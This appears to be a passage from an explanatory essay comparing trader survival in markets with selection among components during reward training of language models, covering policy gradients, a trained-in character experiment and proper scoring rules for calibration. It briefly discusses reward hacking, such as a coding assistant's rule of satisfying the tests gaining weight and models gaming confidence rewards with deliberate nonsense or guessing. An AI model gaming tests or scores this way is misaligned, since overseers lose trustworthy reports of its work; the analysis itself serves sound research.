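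The online lecture QuantEcon's *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics under Recursive Preferences* works through the mathematics. Two traders have the same preferences. One is right about how fast the economy grows, and the other overestimates the rate by ωσ, where σ is the volatility of growth and ω measures optimism. To find out whether the optimist survives, suppose the optimist has lost almost everything, so that the accurate trader's beliefs set prices. The optimist recovers if his or her wealth now grows faster than the accurate trader's. Three channels determine the difference in log growth:

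- Risk premium: +ωσ. The optimist holds more of the risky asset and earns the reward for doing so.
- Volatility: −(ω/γ)(σ + ω/2γ). A more extreme portfolio fluctuates more, which lowers average log growth.
- Saving: +[(1 − ρ)/ρ](ωσ + ω²/2γ). The optimist expects a higher return. If ρ is below 1 this leads to more saving, and if ρ is above 1 to less.

With σ = 0.02 and ω = 0.25, the optimist overestimates growth by half a percentage point. If ρ and γ are both 0.67, preferences are standard and the three terms are +0.005, −0.077 and +0.025. Their sum is negative, so the optimist vanishes. Raising γ to 5 while keeping ρ at 0.67 makes the optimist's portfolio less extreme, although it still contains risky assets worth three and a half times the optimist's wealth. The terms become +0.005, −0.002 and +0.006. Their sum is now positive, so the optimist recovers.

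The same calculation for an accurate trader who has lost almost everything gives the full set of outcomes:

| Risk aversion γ (with ρ = 0.67) | Long-run outcome |
|---|---|
| Below 0.39 | One trader takes everything, and chance decides which |
| 0.39 to 1.47 | The accurate trader takes everything |
| 1.47 to 10.7 | Both survive |
| Above 10.7 | The optimist takes everything |

Pessimists can survive too, but in a much narrower range of cases, because they hold less of the asset that earns the premium. Dindo (2019), in *Survival in speculative markets*, reached similar conclusions for economies where traders may differ in preferences as well as beliefs. A trader with correct beliefs can vanish, or traders with different beliefs can survive together, and small changes in beliefs or risk attitudes don't alter these outcomes. Neither outcome occurs when Epstein–Zin preferences reduce to ordinary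 expected utility.

### The dispute over noise traders

Noise traders are people who trade on beliefs that have no basis in real information. J. Bradford De Long, with Shleifer, Summers and Waldmann (1989), described a market where such traders' beliefs change unpredictably. This makes prices risky even if the underlying assets are safe, which deters better-informed traders from betting heavily against the noise traders. The noise traders then bear more of the risk they create and earn higher average returns for doing so. The model fixes the number of noise traders, so it can't show whether they would last.

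*The Survival of Noise Traders in Financial Markets* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1991) models noise traders who misjudge how much returns vary and have no effect on prices. Overconfident noise traders, who underestimate the risk, invest more and earn more on average. De Long and colleagues concluded that these traders can come to hold a large share of all wealth with a probability close to one, even though they take excessive risks and consume more.

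Blume and Easley accept that noise traders may earn higher average returns, but argue that average returns don't decide who survives. Consider repeated bets at even odds that win with probability 0.7. A bettor who stakes a fraction f of wealth each time has an average growth factor of 1 + 0.4f, which is highest when f is 1, although anyone who stakes everything will sooner or later lose it all. Long-run wealth depends instead on the average log growth per bet, which is

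0.7 ln(1 + f) + 0.3 ln(1 − f)

Under the Kelly rule, a bettor at even odds stakes a fraction f = 2p − 1 of their wealth, where p is the probability of winning, because this makes wealth grow fastest in the long run. If p is 0.7, the best stake is 40%. A Kelly bettor who wrongly believes that p is 0.9 stakes 80%.

| | Stakes 40% | Stakes 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Average factor per bet | 1.16 | 1.32 |
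| Average log growth per bet | +0.08 | −0.07 |
| Average wealth after 100 bets, from $1 | about $2.8 million | about $1.1 trillion |
| Wealth after 70 wins and 30 losses, from $1 | about $3,700 | less than a tenth of a cent |

The bolder bettor's huge average comes from very rare runs of luck, mainly those with around 95 wins in 100. Only about one bettor in 2.5 billion wins that often or more. To finish ahead of the 40% bettor on the same bets, the bolder one needs at least 82 wins, which has a probability of about 0.5%.

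De Long and colleagues argued that although most noise traders might do badly, a few would do so well that the group's share of wealth would still rise. Suppose 1,000 careful bettors stake 40% of their wealth each round and 1,000 bold bettors stake 80%, each on a separate coin that pays even money and wins 70% of the time. After ten rounds, a typical careful bettor has more than doubled the initial stake, while a typical bold one has lost half of it. But the bold group's total wealth is likely to be three or four times the careful group's, because about 150 of its members have won nine or ten times.

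But the lucky traders eventually run out of luck too. Blume and Easley show that the noise traders' eventual share depends on whether the number of traders or time goes to infinity first. If the number of traders does, there are always enough lucky ones, and the noise traders' share rises toward 100%. If the number is fixed, however large, and time goes to infinity, every noise trader falls behind and the group's share goes to zero. They argue that the second order is the right one, since real economies contain finitely many people. This argument is persuasive about long-run survival, but over shorter periods a large group of overconfident traders can still gain on a careful one.

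Part of the 1991 argument still holds. Kogan and colleagues describe it as showing that noise traders may hold portfolios with higher growth rates, not only higher average returns. This can happen when accurate traders bet less than the Kelly rule prescribes. At even odds, if the true probability is 0.7, a correct trader with a risk aversion of 2 stakes 21% of wealth, for a log growth of 0.062. An equally cautious trader who believes the probability is about 0.845 stakes 40%, which gives the maximum log growth of 0.082.

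This advantage, however, depends on the odds staying fixed. Blume and Easley object that prices in the 1991 model come from outside, so the two kinds of trader never really trade with each other. If the overconfident traders in this example came to own almost everything in a real market, the price of a one-dollar claim would rise from 50 cents to about 84 cents. The accurate trader would then bet less heavily on that claim than they do, and if both saved equally, the accurate trader's wealth would grow by nearly 5% per round relative to theirs. Kogan and colleagues add that noise traders may still influence prices when they are nearly broke, which can make it harder for them to recover.

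### Accurate prices from inaccurate traders

When no trader's beliefs are accurate, prices can be more accurate if several traders survive. Kets, Pennock and colleagues simulated such a market in *Betting Strategies, Market Selection, and the Wisdom of Crowds*. An event has a probability of 0.6, and two traders believe it is 0.3 and 0.8. If both bet the full amount the Kelly rule recommends, the second trader ends up with all the wealth and the price goes to 80 cents. If both bet only 1% of that amount, both survive and the price averages 60 cents, which is correct. The first trader then holds about 40% of the wealth on average and the second about 60%, the proportions at which their errors cancel.

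Small bets have this effect because they shrink the volatility penalty on log growth much more than they shrink average returns. Cutting every stake to a hundredth cuts average gains and losses to about a hundredth, but cuts the volatility penalty to about a ten-thousandth. Growth in wealth then depends almost entirely on average gains and losses. When the price is too high, buyers lose on average and sellers gain, and the shift in wealth pulls the price back down. Kets and colleagues proved that if neither trader's wealth is expected to change and both still have some, the price must equal the true probability. They conjecture, with support from the simulations, that the average price converges to the true probability as bets become tiny. For this to happen, the true probability must lie between the two traders' beliefs. If both err in the same direction, only the one closer to the truth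 survives.

A trader who stakes a fraction c of the Kelly bet acts exactly like a full Kelly bettor who mixes their own opinion q with the market price π to form the belief cq + (1 − c)π. *The Wisdom of the Crowd in Dynamic Economies* (Dindo and Massari, 2019) studies traders with such mixed beliefs in a complete market where they also choose how much to save. The paper thus drops the assumption that beliefs are independent of prices. In its example, the true probability is 0.5 and the traders' own opinions are 0.4 and 0.7. Each trader gives 20% weight to their own opinion and 80% to the price.

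When the first trader owns almost everything, the price is close to 40 cents. The second trader then acts on a belief of 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.46, which is more accurate than 0.4, and gains wealth. When the second trader owns almost everything, the price is close to 70 cents, and the first trader acts on a belief of 0.64 and gains wealth. Neither trader can take over the market, and the price stays nearer the truth than either trader's opinion.

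Selection still acts here, but on the beliefs that traders act on. In the simplest version of the model, a trader survives only if those beliefs are as accurate in the long run as the price. If the second trader gave the price a weight of only 10%, that trader would act on a belief of 0.67 when the price was 40 cents, which is less accurate than 0.4, and would vanish. If instead the first trader ignored the price and the second kept the 80% weight, both would survive, but the price would be no more accurate on average than the belief of 0.4, because it can't be more accurate than a survivor's beliefs when those beliefs are fixed, as the first trader's would be.

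Dindo and Massari also prove that the more such traders trust the price, the more accurate it becomes in the long run, if the true probability lies within the range of their opinions. As the weight on their own opinions goes to zero, so does the price's long-run relative entropy from the truth. This may take a very long time, because traders who hardly disagree make only small bets, so wealth moves slowly between them. The weight can't be zero for everyone, because nothing in the model would then determine the price.

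## Does training by reward follow the same equations as a market?

Biologists describe natural selection with the replicator equation, in which a type's share of a population grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the average. Bayes' rule is a special case of this equation, and so is the rule for how wealth moves between traders with logarithmic utility. Training by reward also follows it if we treat a network as a fixed set of components and make a few other simplifying assumptions. These assumptions hold only partly in practice.

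If a type has share xᵢ of the population and fitness fᵢ, meaning its average number of offspring, its share in the next generation is

xᵢ′ = xᵢfᵢ / f̄

where f̄ is the population's average fitness. Shalizi (2009), in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, noticed that Bayes' rule has this form. Hypotheses take the place of types, and their probabilities take the place of shares. The fitness of a hypothesis is the probability it gave to the latest observation. Average fitness is then the overall probability of the observation, which in the betting market was the price. Harper (2010), in *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic*, set out the same correspondence independently.

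Bayes' rule is only a special case because a type's fitness in biology can depend on how common the other types are, while the probability a hypothesis gives to an observation doesn't depend on the other hypotheses. Bayes' rule also never alters a hypothesis or adds a new one, so Shalizi describes it as selection without variation. Shalizi used the analogy to study the case where every hypothesis is wrong. Under fairly general conditions, probability concentrates on the hypotheses with the lowest long-run relative entropy from the truth, just as wealth goes to the trader whose beliefs are least wrong when all traders are equally patient.

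### From evidence to reward

Exponential weights, a standard learning rule also known as Hedge, puts reward in the place of evidence. After each round it multiplies component i's weight by exp(ηrᵢ), where rᵢ is the component's reward and η is a learning rate, and then rescales the weights to add up to one:

wᵢ′ = wᵢ exp(ηrᵢ) / Σ wⱼ exp(ηrⱼ)

This is the replicator equation with exp(ηrᵢ) as fitness. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) describes this equivalence as well known. If the reward is the log of the probability that a component assigned to the outcome, and η is 1, the exponential cancels the logarithm and the update becomes Bayes' rule. Components that start with equal weights and hold the three traders' beliefs then gain and lose weight exactly as the traders gained and lost wealth. If η is ½, the weights change less. When A occurs, the weight of the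 component that believes 0.9 rises from 33.3% to 37.1%, compared with 40.9% when η is 1.

With other rewards the arithmetic is the same, but the component with the highest total reward gains the most weight, whether or not it is accurate. Suppose the coding assistant's two rules start with equal weights and η is 1. If the rule of satisfying the tests earns five more points than the other over 100 tasks, it ends with about 148 times the other's weight. Shalizi notes that nearly all the main theorems still hold for other measures of loss, provided that each hypothesis's average loss converges.

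Sometimes we can translate rewards into beliefs. Suppose one component earns a point on rainy days and nothing on dry ones, and another does the reverse. If η is 1, a rainy day multiplies the first component's weight by e relative to the second's. Bayes' rule would shift the weights of two forecasters by about the same factor if they had given rain probabilities of 73% and 27%, because 73/27 is about e. The weights therefore change as if the components held those beliefs.

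This translation is impossible if one component earns at least as much as another in every situation and more in some. A forecast's probabilities must add up to 100%, so a forecast that gives some outcomes a higher probability than a rival does must give others a lower one. *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games* (Ruiz-Serra, Ay and Harré, 2026) proves this impossibility for two-player games, where the situations are the other player's moves. The coding assistant's rule of satisfying the tests is such a component, so we can't explain its success as that of a better forecast about which tasks will come up.

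The guarantees differ too. The market price's log loss can exceed the best trader's only by a limited amount, and that limit doesn't depend on the number of rounds. For rewards between 0 and 1, Hennes and colleagues use a bound on regret (how much less a learner earned than the best fixed strategy in hindsight would have) that grows with the square root of the number of rounds. With three components and 10,000 rounds, this bound is about 148 points, compared with about 1.1 for the market with three equally rich traders. The bounds differ because a price averages beliefs, so opposite errors can cancel, whereas a policy that picks one component at random earns only the average of their rewards.

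### What policy gradients do

Engineers usually train language models with policy gradient methods. The simplest, REINFORCE, repeatedly moves the model's parameters a small step in the direction that raises expected reward fastest. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) treats each complete response to a prompt as a single action.

To work out how this changes the weights of components, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, analyze a policy that picks one of several fixed components at random for each response. Each component has an adjustable score zᵢ, and its weight is

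wᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(zⱼ)

This formula, the softmax, turns any list of scores into probabilities. If component i earns rᵢ on average over the training tasks, the policy earns r̄ = Σ wᵢrᵢ. Raising zᵢ slightly raises wᵢ at the rate wᵢ(1 − wᵢ) and lowers each other weight wⱼ at the rate wᵢwⱼ. Adding up the effects on the policy's reward gives

∂r̄/∂zᵢ = wᵢ(rᵢ − r̄)

Ordinary policy gradient changes each score at this rate. Natural policy gradient measures the size of a step by how much it changes the policy's probabilities, not by how far it moves the scores, and this removes the factor wᵢ. Scores then change at the rate rᵢ − r̄, and the weights follow

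dwᵢ/dt = wᵢ(rᵢ − r̄)

which is the replicator equation in continuous time. The log of the ratio between two components' weights grows at the rate rᵢ − rⱼ, just as the log ratio of two traders' wealth grew by the difference between their relative entropies.

The extra factor wᵢ in ordinary policy gradient arises because a component gets credit only for the responses it produces, which are a fraction wᵢ of the total. In a market, by contrast, a poor trader earns the same return per dollar as a rich one with the same belief. Suppose three components have weights of 60%, 35% and 5%, and average rewards of 0.9, 0 and 1. Under natural policy gradient, the third component, which has the highest reward, gains on the first from the start and catches up after about 25 units of time. Under ordinary policy gradient, the first component's score initially rises nine times as fast as the third's. The ratio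 of their weights grows from 12 to about 90 before it starts to shrink, and the third component needs more than 1,000 units of time to catch up.

Barzdukas and colleagues proved that every component earning less than the maximum still vanishes eventually. If several components tie for the maximum, the replicator equation preserves the ratios between them, but ordinary policy gradient keeps increasing the lead of whichever started ahead. They left open whether the trailing ones vanish. In this model they do. The changes in the scores always add up to zero, and the inferior components' scores fall without limit, so some other score must rise without limit. The difference in exp(−z) between two tied components never changes, which limits how high the trailing component's score can go, so only the leader's can rise forever.

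The extra factor also slows recovery when rewards change. Hennes and colleagues tested this in a game where a player wins a point by matching an opponent's choice of heads or tails and loses one otherwise. The opponent played heads for the first 40% of the rounds, then tails, and the player also had a third option that always lost. The regret of exponential weights stayed constant however long the game was, while ordinary policy gradient's regret grew in proportion to the game's length. Under policy gradient, tails had so little weight by the time the opponent switched that its score hardly moved.

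Many training runs also include a penalty that stops selection early. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) describes the usual version, which subtracts λ times the relative entropy between the current policy and the starting one from the expected reward. If the components never produce the same response, each component's best weight under this penalty is proportional to its starting weight times exp(rᵢ/λ). If λ is 0.1, two components that start with equal weights and earn rewards of 0.6 and 0.5 end at 73% and 27%, so neither vanishes however long training lasts.

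### Matching markets to training

The formulas give the following correspondence.

| Market | Training by reward |
|---|---|
| Trader | Component |
| Wealth share | Weight |
| Initial wealth | Weight when training by reward begins |
| Price, the wealth-weighted average of beliefs | Policy, the weighted average of the components' action probabilities |
| Log of a trader's return in one round | Learning rate times reward |
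| Relative entropy of a trader's belief | Average reward lost through inaccuracy |
| Log of the discount factor | Average reward for anything else, such as brevity |
| Survival index | Total average reward |

Rewards add up in a component's score, while returns multiply a trader's wealth, so a reward corresponds to the log of a return. If the reward were instead a bettor's profit on favorable bets at fixed odds, a component that always staked everything would take over, but a trader who did the same would go broke.

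An accurate component that gives long answers can lose to a less accurate one if the scoring penalizes length, just as an accurate but impatient trader can vanish from a market.

The assumptions behind the market theorems have counterparts as well.

| Assumption about markets | Counterpart in training | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Traders can bet on every outcome | Whenever components disagree, some training task rewards them differently | Not for situations missing from training |
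| All discount factors are equal | Reward depends only on accuracy | Rarely |
| Total endowment has a ceiling, and consumption is most valuable when scarce | Weights add up to one, so one component gains only if others lose | In a mixture, yes; in a network, not necessarily |
| Every trader receives some of the endowment | Every component sometimes determines a response | Not for behavior the model never tries |
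| Finitely many traders live forever and ignore their effect on prices | The components are fixed, and training never ends | No |
| Traders maximize expected utility under their own beliefs | Components act on their beliefs to earn reward | Nothing ensures it |
| No trader rules out a possible event | No single reward is infinitely negative | Yes, unless the reward is a log-probability |
| Beliefs don't affect the true probabilities | The policy doesn't affect later tasks or how they are scored | With a fixed set of tests, yes |

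### The Alice and Bob experiment

Barzdukas and colleagues also trained a real language model to resemble their idealized mixture. They started with Gemma 3 1B Instruct, a small Google model, and a set of multiple-choice questions. Each question appeared in two versions, identical except for a line at the top reading "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B". The researchers wrote answers for two characters, Alice and Bob, who both begin by giving their name. Alice answers correctly under label A and refuses under label B, while Bob does the opposite. After training to imitate 1,500 of these answers, based on 375 questions, the model answered as Alice about half the time and as Bob the other half.

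The researchers then trained the model by reward on 480 questions, all with label A. It earned a point for each correct answer and nothing for the name it used. Over five runs, the probability of answering as Alice rose to nearly 1. Accuracy under label A rose from 0.40 to 0.63, close to the original model's 0.65, while accuracy under label B fell from 0.40 to 0. The model can't have forgotten the answers, because the questions were the same under both labels. Training on label B instead selected Bob and reduced accuracy under label A to zero.

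Accuracy under label A should have roughly doubled, since Alice's share of the answers rose from half to nearly all. It rose less because the researchers measured accuracy by always taking the model's most probable next word, which exaggerates small imbalances between the characters. In preliminary runs where they instead sampled words according to the model's probabilities, accuracy rose from 0.30 to 0.60.

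The effect also appeared in other models and with other ways of distinguishing the characters:

| Version of the experiment | Accuracy on trained questions | Accuracy on the others |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 38.3% → 79.1% | 38.5% → 0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 31.4% → 65.0% | 34.5% → 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 46.4% → 91.8% | 44.3% → 0% |
| Systematically wrong answers instead of refusals | 40% → 65% | 40% → 15% |
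| Two different question sets, without labels | 17.2% → 34.3% | 36.5% → 0% |
| Reasoning in English or Chinese instead of names | 38% → 87% | 55% → 11% |

In the last version, the researchers trained the model only under label B, where the character who reasoned in Chinese gave correct answers. The share of answers under label A that used Chinese reasoning then rose from 40% to 95%, although the reward never depended on the language.

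Another version resembles an incomplete market. The questions had year labels, and the model learned from examples to imitate three characters, who answered correctly up to 2024, 2025 or 2026 and refused later questions. The examples were split 80%, 15% and 5% among them. After training by reward on 2025 questions, the model answered as the 2025 character 81% of the time. The 2026 character would have earned the same reward on those questions, so reward could not separate the two, just as betting cannot separate traders who disagree only about events that nobody can bet on. The replicator equation would have preserved their 3-to-1 ratio, giving the 2025 character at most 75%. The extra few points fit ordinary policy gradient, which favors characters that start out more common, but the difference is too small to show which equation the training followed. Further training on 2026 questions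 raised the 2026 character's share to 96%. Accuracy on 2027 questions stayed at zero throughout because no character answered them.

These results show that training by reward can select among components much as the equations predict, but the researchers made this unusually easy. They put the characters into the model themselves, and in the main experiment the choice between them depended on a single name near the start of the answer, so reward could change that choice without changing much else. Most of the models were small, the answers were mostly very short, and the researchers found it difficult to relax several of these simplifications at once. The experiment therefore doesn't show how often ordinary training produces separable components. It also doesn't test true beliefs against false ones, because Alice and Bob know the same answers.

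### Where networks differ from the model

Components in a real network change while they compete. Iacovacci (2026) points out in *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference* that evolution matches Bayes' rule only under pure selection, without mutation. With mutation, the change in average fitness has two parts, one from selection among existing types and one from mutation.

*Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) found a similar division in a small language model that solved arithmetic puzzles written in unfamiliar symbols. Some puzzles asked for the result of a series of operations, which is easiest to find by working forward. Others gave the result and asked for the starting number, which is easiest to find by working backward. The researchers taught the model both strategies, which it at first used at random. Training by reward on longer puzzles then raised its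 accuracy to at least 95%, while models that had learned only one strategy leveled off at about 60% (forward) or 50% (backward). The model developed no new strategy. Most of the gain came from choosing the right strategy for each puzzle, and a smaller part came from carrying it out better.

This supports the idea that reward mainly selects among what a model can already do, but the selection appears to act separately on each kind of puzzle, as if each trader in a market had a separate account for each kind of event. When 90% of the training puzzles suited forward reasoning, the model used it on about 90% of puzzles. A mixture with one weight per strategy would have moved toward using it on all of them.

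Components also share parameters, so a reward for one can strengthen or weaken another. If the scores depend on shared parameters, the chain rule of calculus changes the equation for ordinary policy gradient to

dzᵢ/dt = Σ Kᵢⱼwⱼ(rⱼ − r̄)

where Kᵢⱼ measures how much a parameter change that raises component j's score also raises component i's. Suppose three equally weighted components earn 1, 0.4 and 0.5, each has K = 1 with itself, and only the first two overlap, with K = 0.5. The second component's score falls at a rate of 0.017 and the third's at 0.044, although the third earns more. The second benefits from its overlap with the winner, like a trader who receives part of another's profits. Competing circuits inside a network can therefore last longer than their own earnings would allow.

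A trader who loses money has less to bet in the next round. The components of a neural network have no such budget, except in systems built around explicit auctions, because nothing in the network records what each has earned. A component's influence depends on the current parameters, and an update from an unrelated task can restore or erase it. Reward also usually goes to a complete response, so a component that contributed a mistaken step can gain influence if the final answer happens to be right. In the market, by contrast, each trader's wealth changes every round according to that trader's own predictions.

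Selection by reward also does not have to produce a component that seeks reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) describes a person who trains a system by pressing a button whenever the system puts trash in a can. The reward strengthens the system's trash-handling circuits, as in Mallen and Shlegeris's similar example. If the system later discovers that the button causes these changes, it has no evident reason to press the button itself, because thoughts about the button never helped it succeed earlier. Turner accepts that training selects for high reward, but argues that it selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. If a system earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object in sight, training favors seeking red objects just as strongly.

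Turner's argument concerns policy gradient methods, and the essay leaves open how pretraining on text would change it. Pretraining includes text about reward, so a language model may already contain a component that aims at high scores before policy gradient training begins, and reward could then strengthen it. But reward alone would not favor this component over one that aims at finishing the task, as long as both always lead to the same actions during training.

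## Which rewards favor accurate probabilities, and which favor exaggerated ones?

Exaggeration is costly in a betting market, although nobody designed a penalty for it. Wealth compounds, so average log growth determines which traders survive, and a trader who stakes nearly everything on one outcome has little left to bet if the other occurs. Reinforcement learning, or training by reward, adds rewards up instead. A bad result today doesn't reduce the reward a component can get tomorrow, so the algorithm maximizes average reward and penalizes overconfidence only as much as the designer's reward function does.

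### One event, four rewards

Suppose a model reports a probability q for an event that happens 70% of the time. A designer could score the report in at least four ways:

- The log score pays the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened.
- The Brier score, written here as a reward, pays 1 minus the squared difference between q and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.
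- The linear payoff is the probability that the model gave to what happened.
- The right-answer reward pays one point if the model gave more than half the probability to what happened, and nothing otherwise.

| Report | Log score | Brier score | Linear payoff | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −0.632 | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | −0.611 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| 0.9 | −0.765 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
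| 1.0 | minus infinity | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The log and Brier scores favor accurate probabilities because the expected score is best when the reported probability equals the true one. The linear payoff favors exaggeration. If an event happens 70% of the time, raising the reported probability by 0.1 gains 0.1 in 70% of cases and loses 0.1 in the other 30%, so the expected payoff keeps rising until the report reaches certainty. The right-answer reward is the same for every report above one half, so it doesn't favor any of them over the others.

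The linear payoff arises in ordinary training. If a model picks its answer at random according to its own probabilities and earns a point when it is right, its expected reward equals the probability it put on the correct option, as *SanSi* (2026) points out. The last two columns of the table come from the same rule, one point for a correct answer, applied to different probabilities. The reward pushes q toward 1 if q is how often the model gives an answer, but does not depend on q if q is a confidence that the model states beside its answer. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) accordingly classes the right-answer reward as biased toward neither overconfidence nor underconfidence. But such a reward does not correct a stated confidence that drifts for other reasons.

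*SanSi* fixes the first case by subtracting from the reward the probability that the model gave to the answer it picked. Suppose the model answers "yes" 90% of the time, but "yes" is right only 70% of the time. A "yes" then gets an average reward of 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2 and a "no" gets 0.3 − 0.1 = +0.2, so training makes "yes" less common. The two average rewards are equal when the model says "yes" 70% of the time. If the algorithm treats the subtracted probability as fixed, the average update points in the direction that improves the Brier score.

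### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster who believes p can't expect to earn more by reporting anything else, and strictly proper if every other report earns less. For the log score the proof takes three lines. The expected score from reporting q, minus the expected score from reporting the truth p, is

Σ p(s) ln q(s) − Σ p(s) ln p(s) = Σ p(s) ln[q(s)/p(s)]

≤ Σ p(s)[q(s)/p(s) − 1]

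= Σ q(s) − Σ p(s) = 0

The second line holds because ln x ≤ x − 1, with equality only when x = 1. The shortfall in expected score from reporting q when the true probability is p is the relative entropy I(p, q), so components rewarded by the log score compete on the same terms as equally patient traders in a complete market. For the Brier score, the shortfall is (q − p)², which is 0.04 for a report of 0.9 when the true probability is 0.7.

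There are many other proper rules, and *Informational Substitutes* (2017) gives the standard recipe for all of them. It starts from any convex (upward-curving) function of the true probability, which gives an honest forecaster's average reward. The average reward for a fixed report is a straight line in the true probability, and the recipe makes this line touch the curve where the report equals the true probability. With the Brier score, the curve is 1 − p + p², where p is the true probability, and the line for a report of 0.9 is 0.19 + 0.8p. The two meet at p = 0.9, and the line lies below the curve everywhere else.

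All strictly proper rules have the same best report, but they can rank two wrong reports differently. In the market with a true probability of 0.7, the trader who believed 0.6 eventually took all the money from the one who believed 0.79. The log score would also favor 0.6, but the Brier score would favor 0.79 because it is closer to 0.7 in percentage points. When no component is accurate, the designer's choice of proper rule can determine which inaccurate one is selected.

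The rules also differ in whether they penalize overstatement more than understatement. If the true probability is 0.7, the log score deducts 0.154 for a report of 0.9 and 0.082 for a report of 0.5, while the Brier score deducts 0.04 for either. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* describes a family of rewards called Overconfidence-k, which peak at the true probability but penalize overstatement less than understatement. With k = 10, the losses are about 0.013 for 0.9 and 0.018 for 0.5. A perfectly trained model would report 0.7 under any of these rules, but a model that still makes errors has more reason to avoid overconfidence under the log score.

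### When the model also chooses the answer

A language model chooses the answer whose correctness it then has to predict, whereas a weather forecaster has no control over whether it rains. If the Brier score is the only reward, a model could therefore earn the maximum of one point every time by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating a confidence of zero.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, close the loophole by adding a point for correctness and using the squared error as a penalty. If x is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

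x − (q − x)²

For an answer with probability p of being correct, the average reward is highest when the stated confidence q equals p, where it is p². With calibrated confidence, an answer with a 70% chance of being right earns 0.49 on average, one with a 50% chance earns 0.25, and deliberate nonsense earns zero. The model therefore does best by giving its most probable answer and stating its true confidence.

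Adding a point for correctness to the log score doesn't work. A model that is honestly 50% sure would score 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while deliberate nonsense with zero confidence would score zero. Nonsense scores higher than any answer with less than about a 65% chance of being right. Damani and colleagues show that their result extends to other proper scores as long as the score is bounded and correctness counts for enough. The log score's unlimited penalty protects well against overconfidence when the question is fixed, but it gives the model a reason to avoid hard questions when the question can vary.

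### Selection that is too strong

A proper score can still lead to exaggerated probabilities if selection acts on it too strongly. Exponential weights match Bayes' rule when the reward is the log score and the learning rate η is 1. Suppose two components represent two possible diagnoses, and the evidence so far favors the first by 7 to 3. At η = 1 the mixture gives the first diagnosis 70%. In general the odds are (7/3)^η, so the mixture gives it 84% at η = 2 and 97% at η = 4. These higher rates have the same effect as counting every piece of evidence two or four times. With enough further evidence, the right diagnosis would win at any of the three rates, but until then the mixture is overconfident at η = 2 and η = 4.

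Something similar happens when developers train on human preferences. They usually fit a scoring model to people's comparisons between answers, then train the language model on those scores, with the usual penalty for moving away from the starting policy. This multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(γ × score), in the notation of *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026). A larger γ means a weaker penalty. If 70% of people prefer the first of two answers, the usual fitting method makes their scores differ by ln(7/3). A model that initially gives both answers equally often will then learn to give the first 70% of the time if γ is 1, and 99.98% if γ is 10.

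Markets have no such dial, even when traders have low risk aversion. Storkey, Millin and Geras (2012), in *Isoelastic Agents and Wealth Updates in Machine Learning Markets*, proved that wealth still follows Bayes' rule exactly, applied to the probability a trader acts on instead of the one the trader believes. In the earlier example, a trader with low risk aversion who believed 0.7 put about 84% on A, so the rule applies to the 84%. Such traders thus go through ordinary selection with exaggerated beliefs, and lose more when they are wrong.

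### When guessing pays

Often a model reports no probability and either gives an answer or responds "I don't know." If a correct answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, any guess that could be right has a higher expected score than "I don't know." Even a random guess at a stranger's birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average. Kalai and colleagues (2025) state in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that under right-or-wrong grading, "I don't know" is never the best response, whatever the model's beliefs. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined used such grading.

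A penalty for wrong answers creates a threshold. If a wrong answer costs k points and silence earns zero, answering with a probability p of being right earns p − k(1 − p) on average. This is positive only when

p > k/(1 + k)

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Answer only if more confident than |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 4 | 80% |
| 9 | 90% |

To set a confidence threshold of t, the designer makes the penalty for a wrong answer t/(1 − t). Kalai and colleagues recommend stating the threshold in the instructions. If the instructions omit it, a model that abstains often will score better under some penalties and one that rarely abstains will score better under others, and no imperfect model can be best under all of them.

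A single threshold gives a model no reason to distinguish 81% from 99%. But Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, show that averaging over many thresholds produces a proper scoring rule. The model states its confidence q once, and answers at every threshold t from 0 to 1 that q exceeds. A correct answer earns 1, a wrong one −1, and silence 2t − 1, so answering and staying silent have the same expected reward when the probability of being correct is t. The average reward over all thresholds is x − (q − x)², where x is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Damani and colleagues use the same reward. Giving more weight to thresholds near 0 and 1 produces a version of the log score instead.

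This also explains how much exaggeration lowers the score. A model that has a 70% chance of being right but states 90% will answer at every threshold between 70% and 90%, where it would have scored higher by not answering. Averaged over all thresholds, these losses come to 0.04, the gap between 0.79 and 0.75 in the Brier column.

A correct formula can still fail if the training algorithm discards part of it. When Wu and colleagues instead put a randomly chosen threshold in each prompt and trained on the matching penalty, the model abstained about equally often at every threshold. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traced much of the failure to GRPO, the algorithm Wu and colleagues used. GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides by the standard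 deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are. Suppose six of eight responses are wrong and two abstain. After the division, each abstention counts as +1.73 and each wrong answer as −0.58, whether the penalty for a wrong answer is one point or nine. The size of the penalty matters only in groups that contain correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and such groups were rare.

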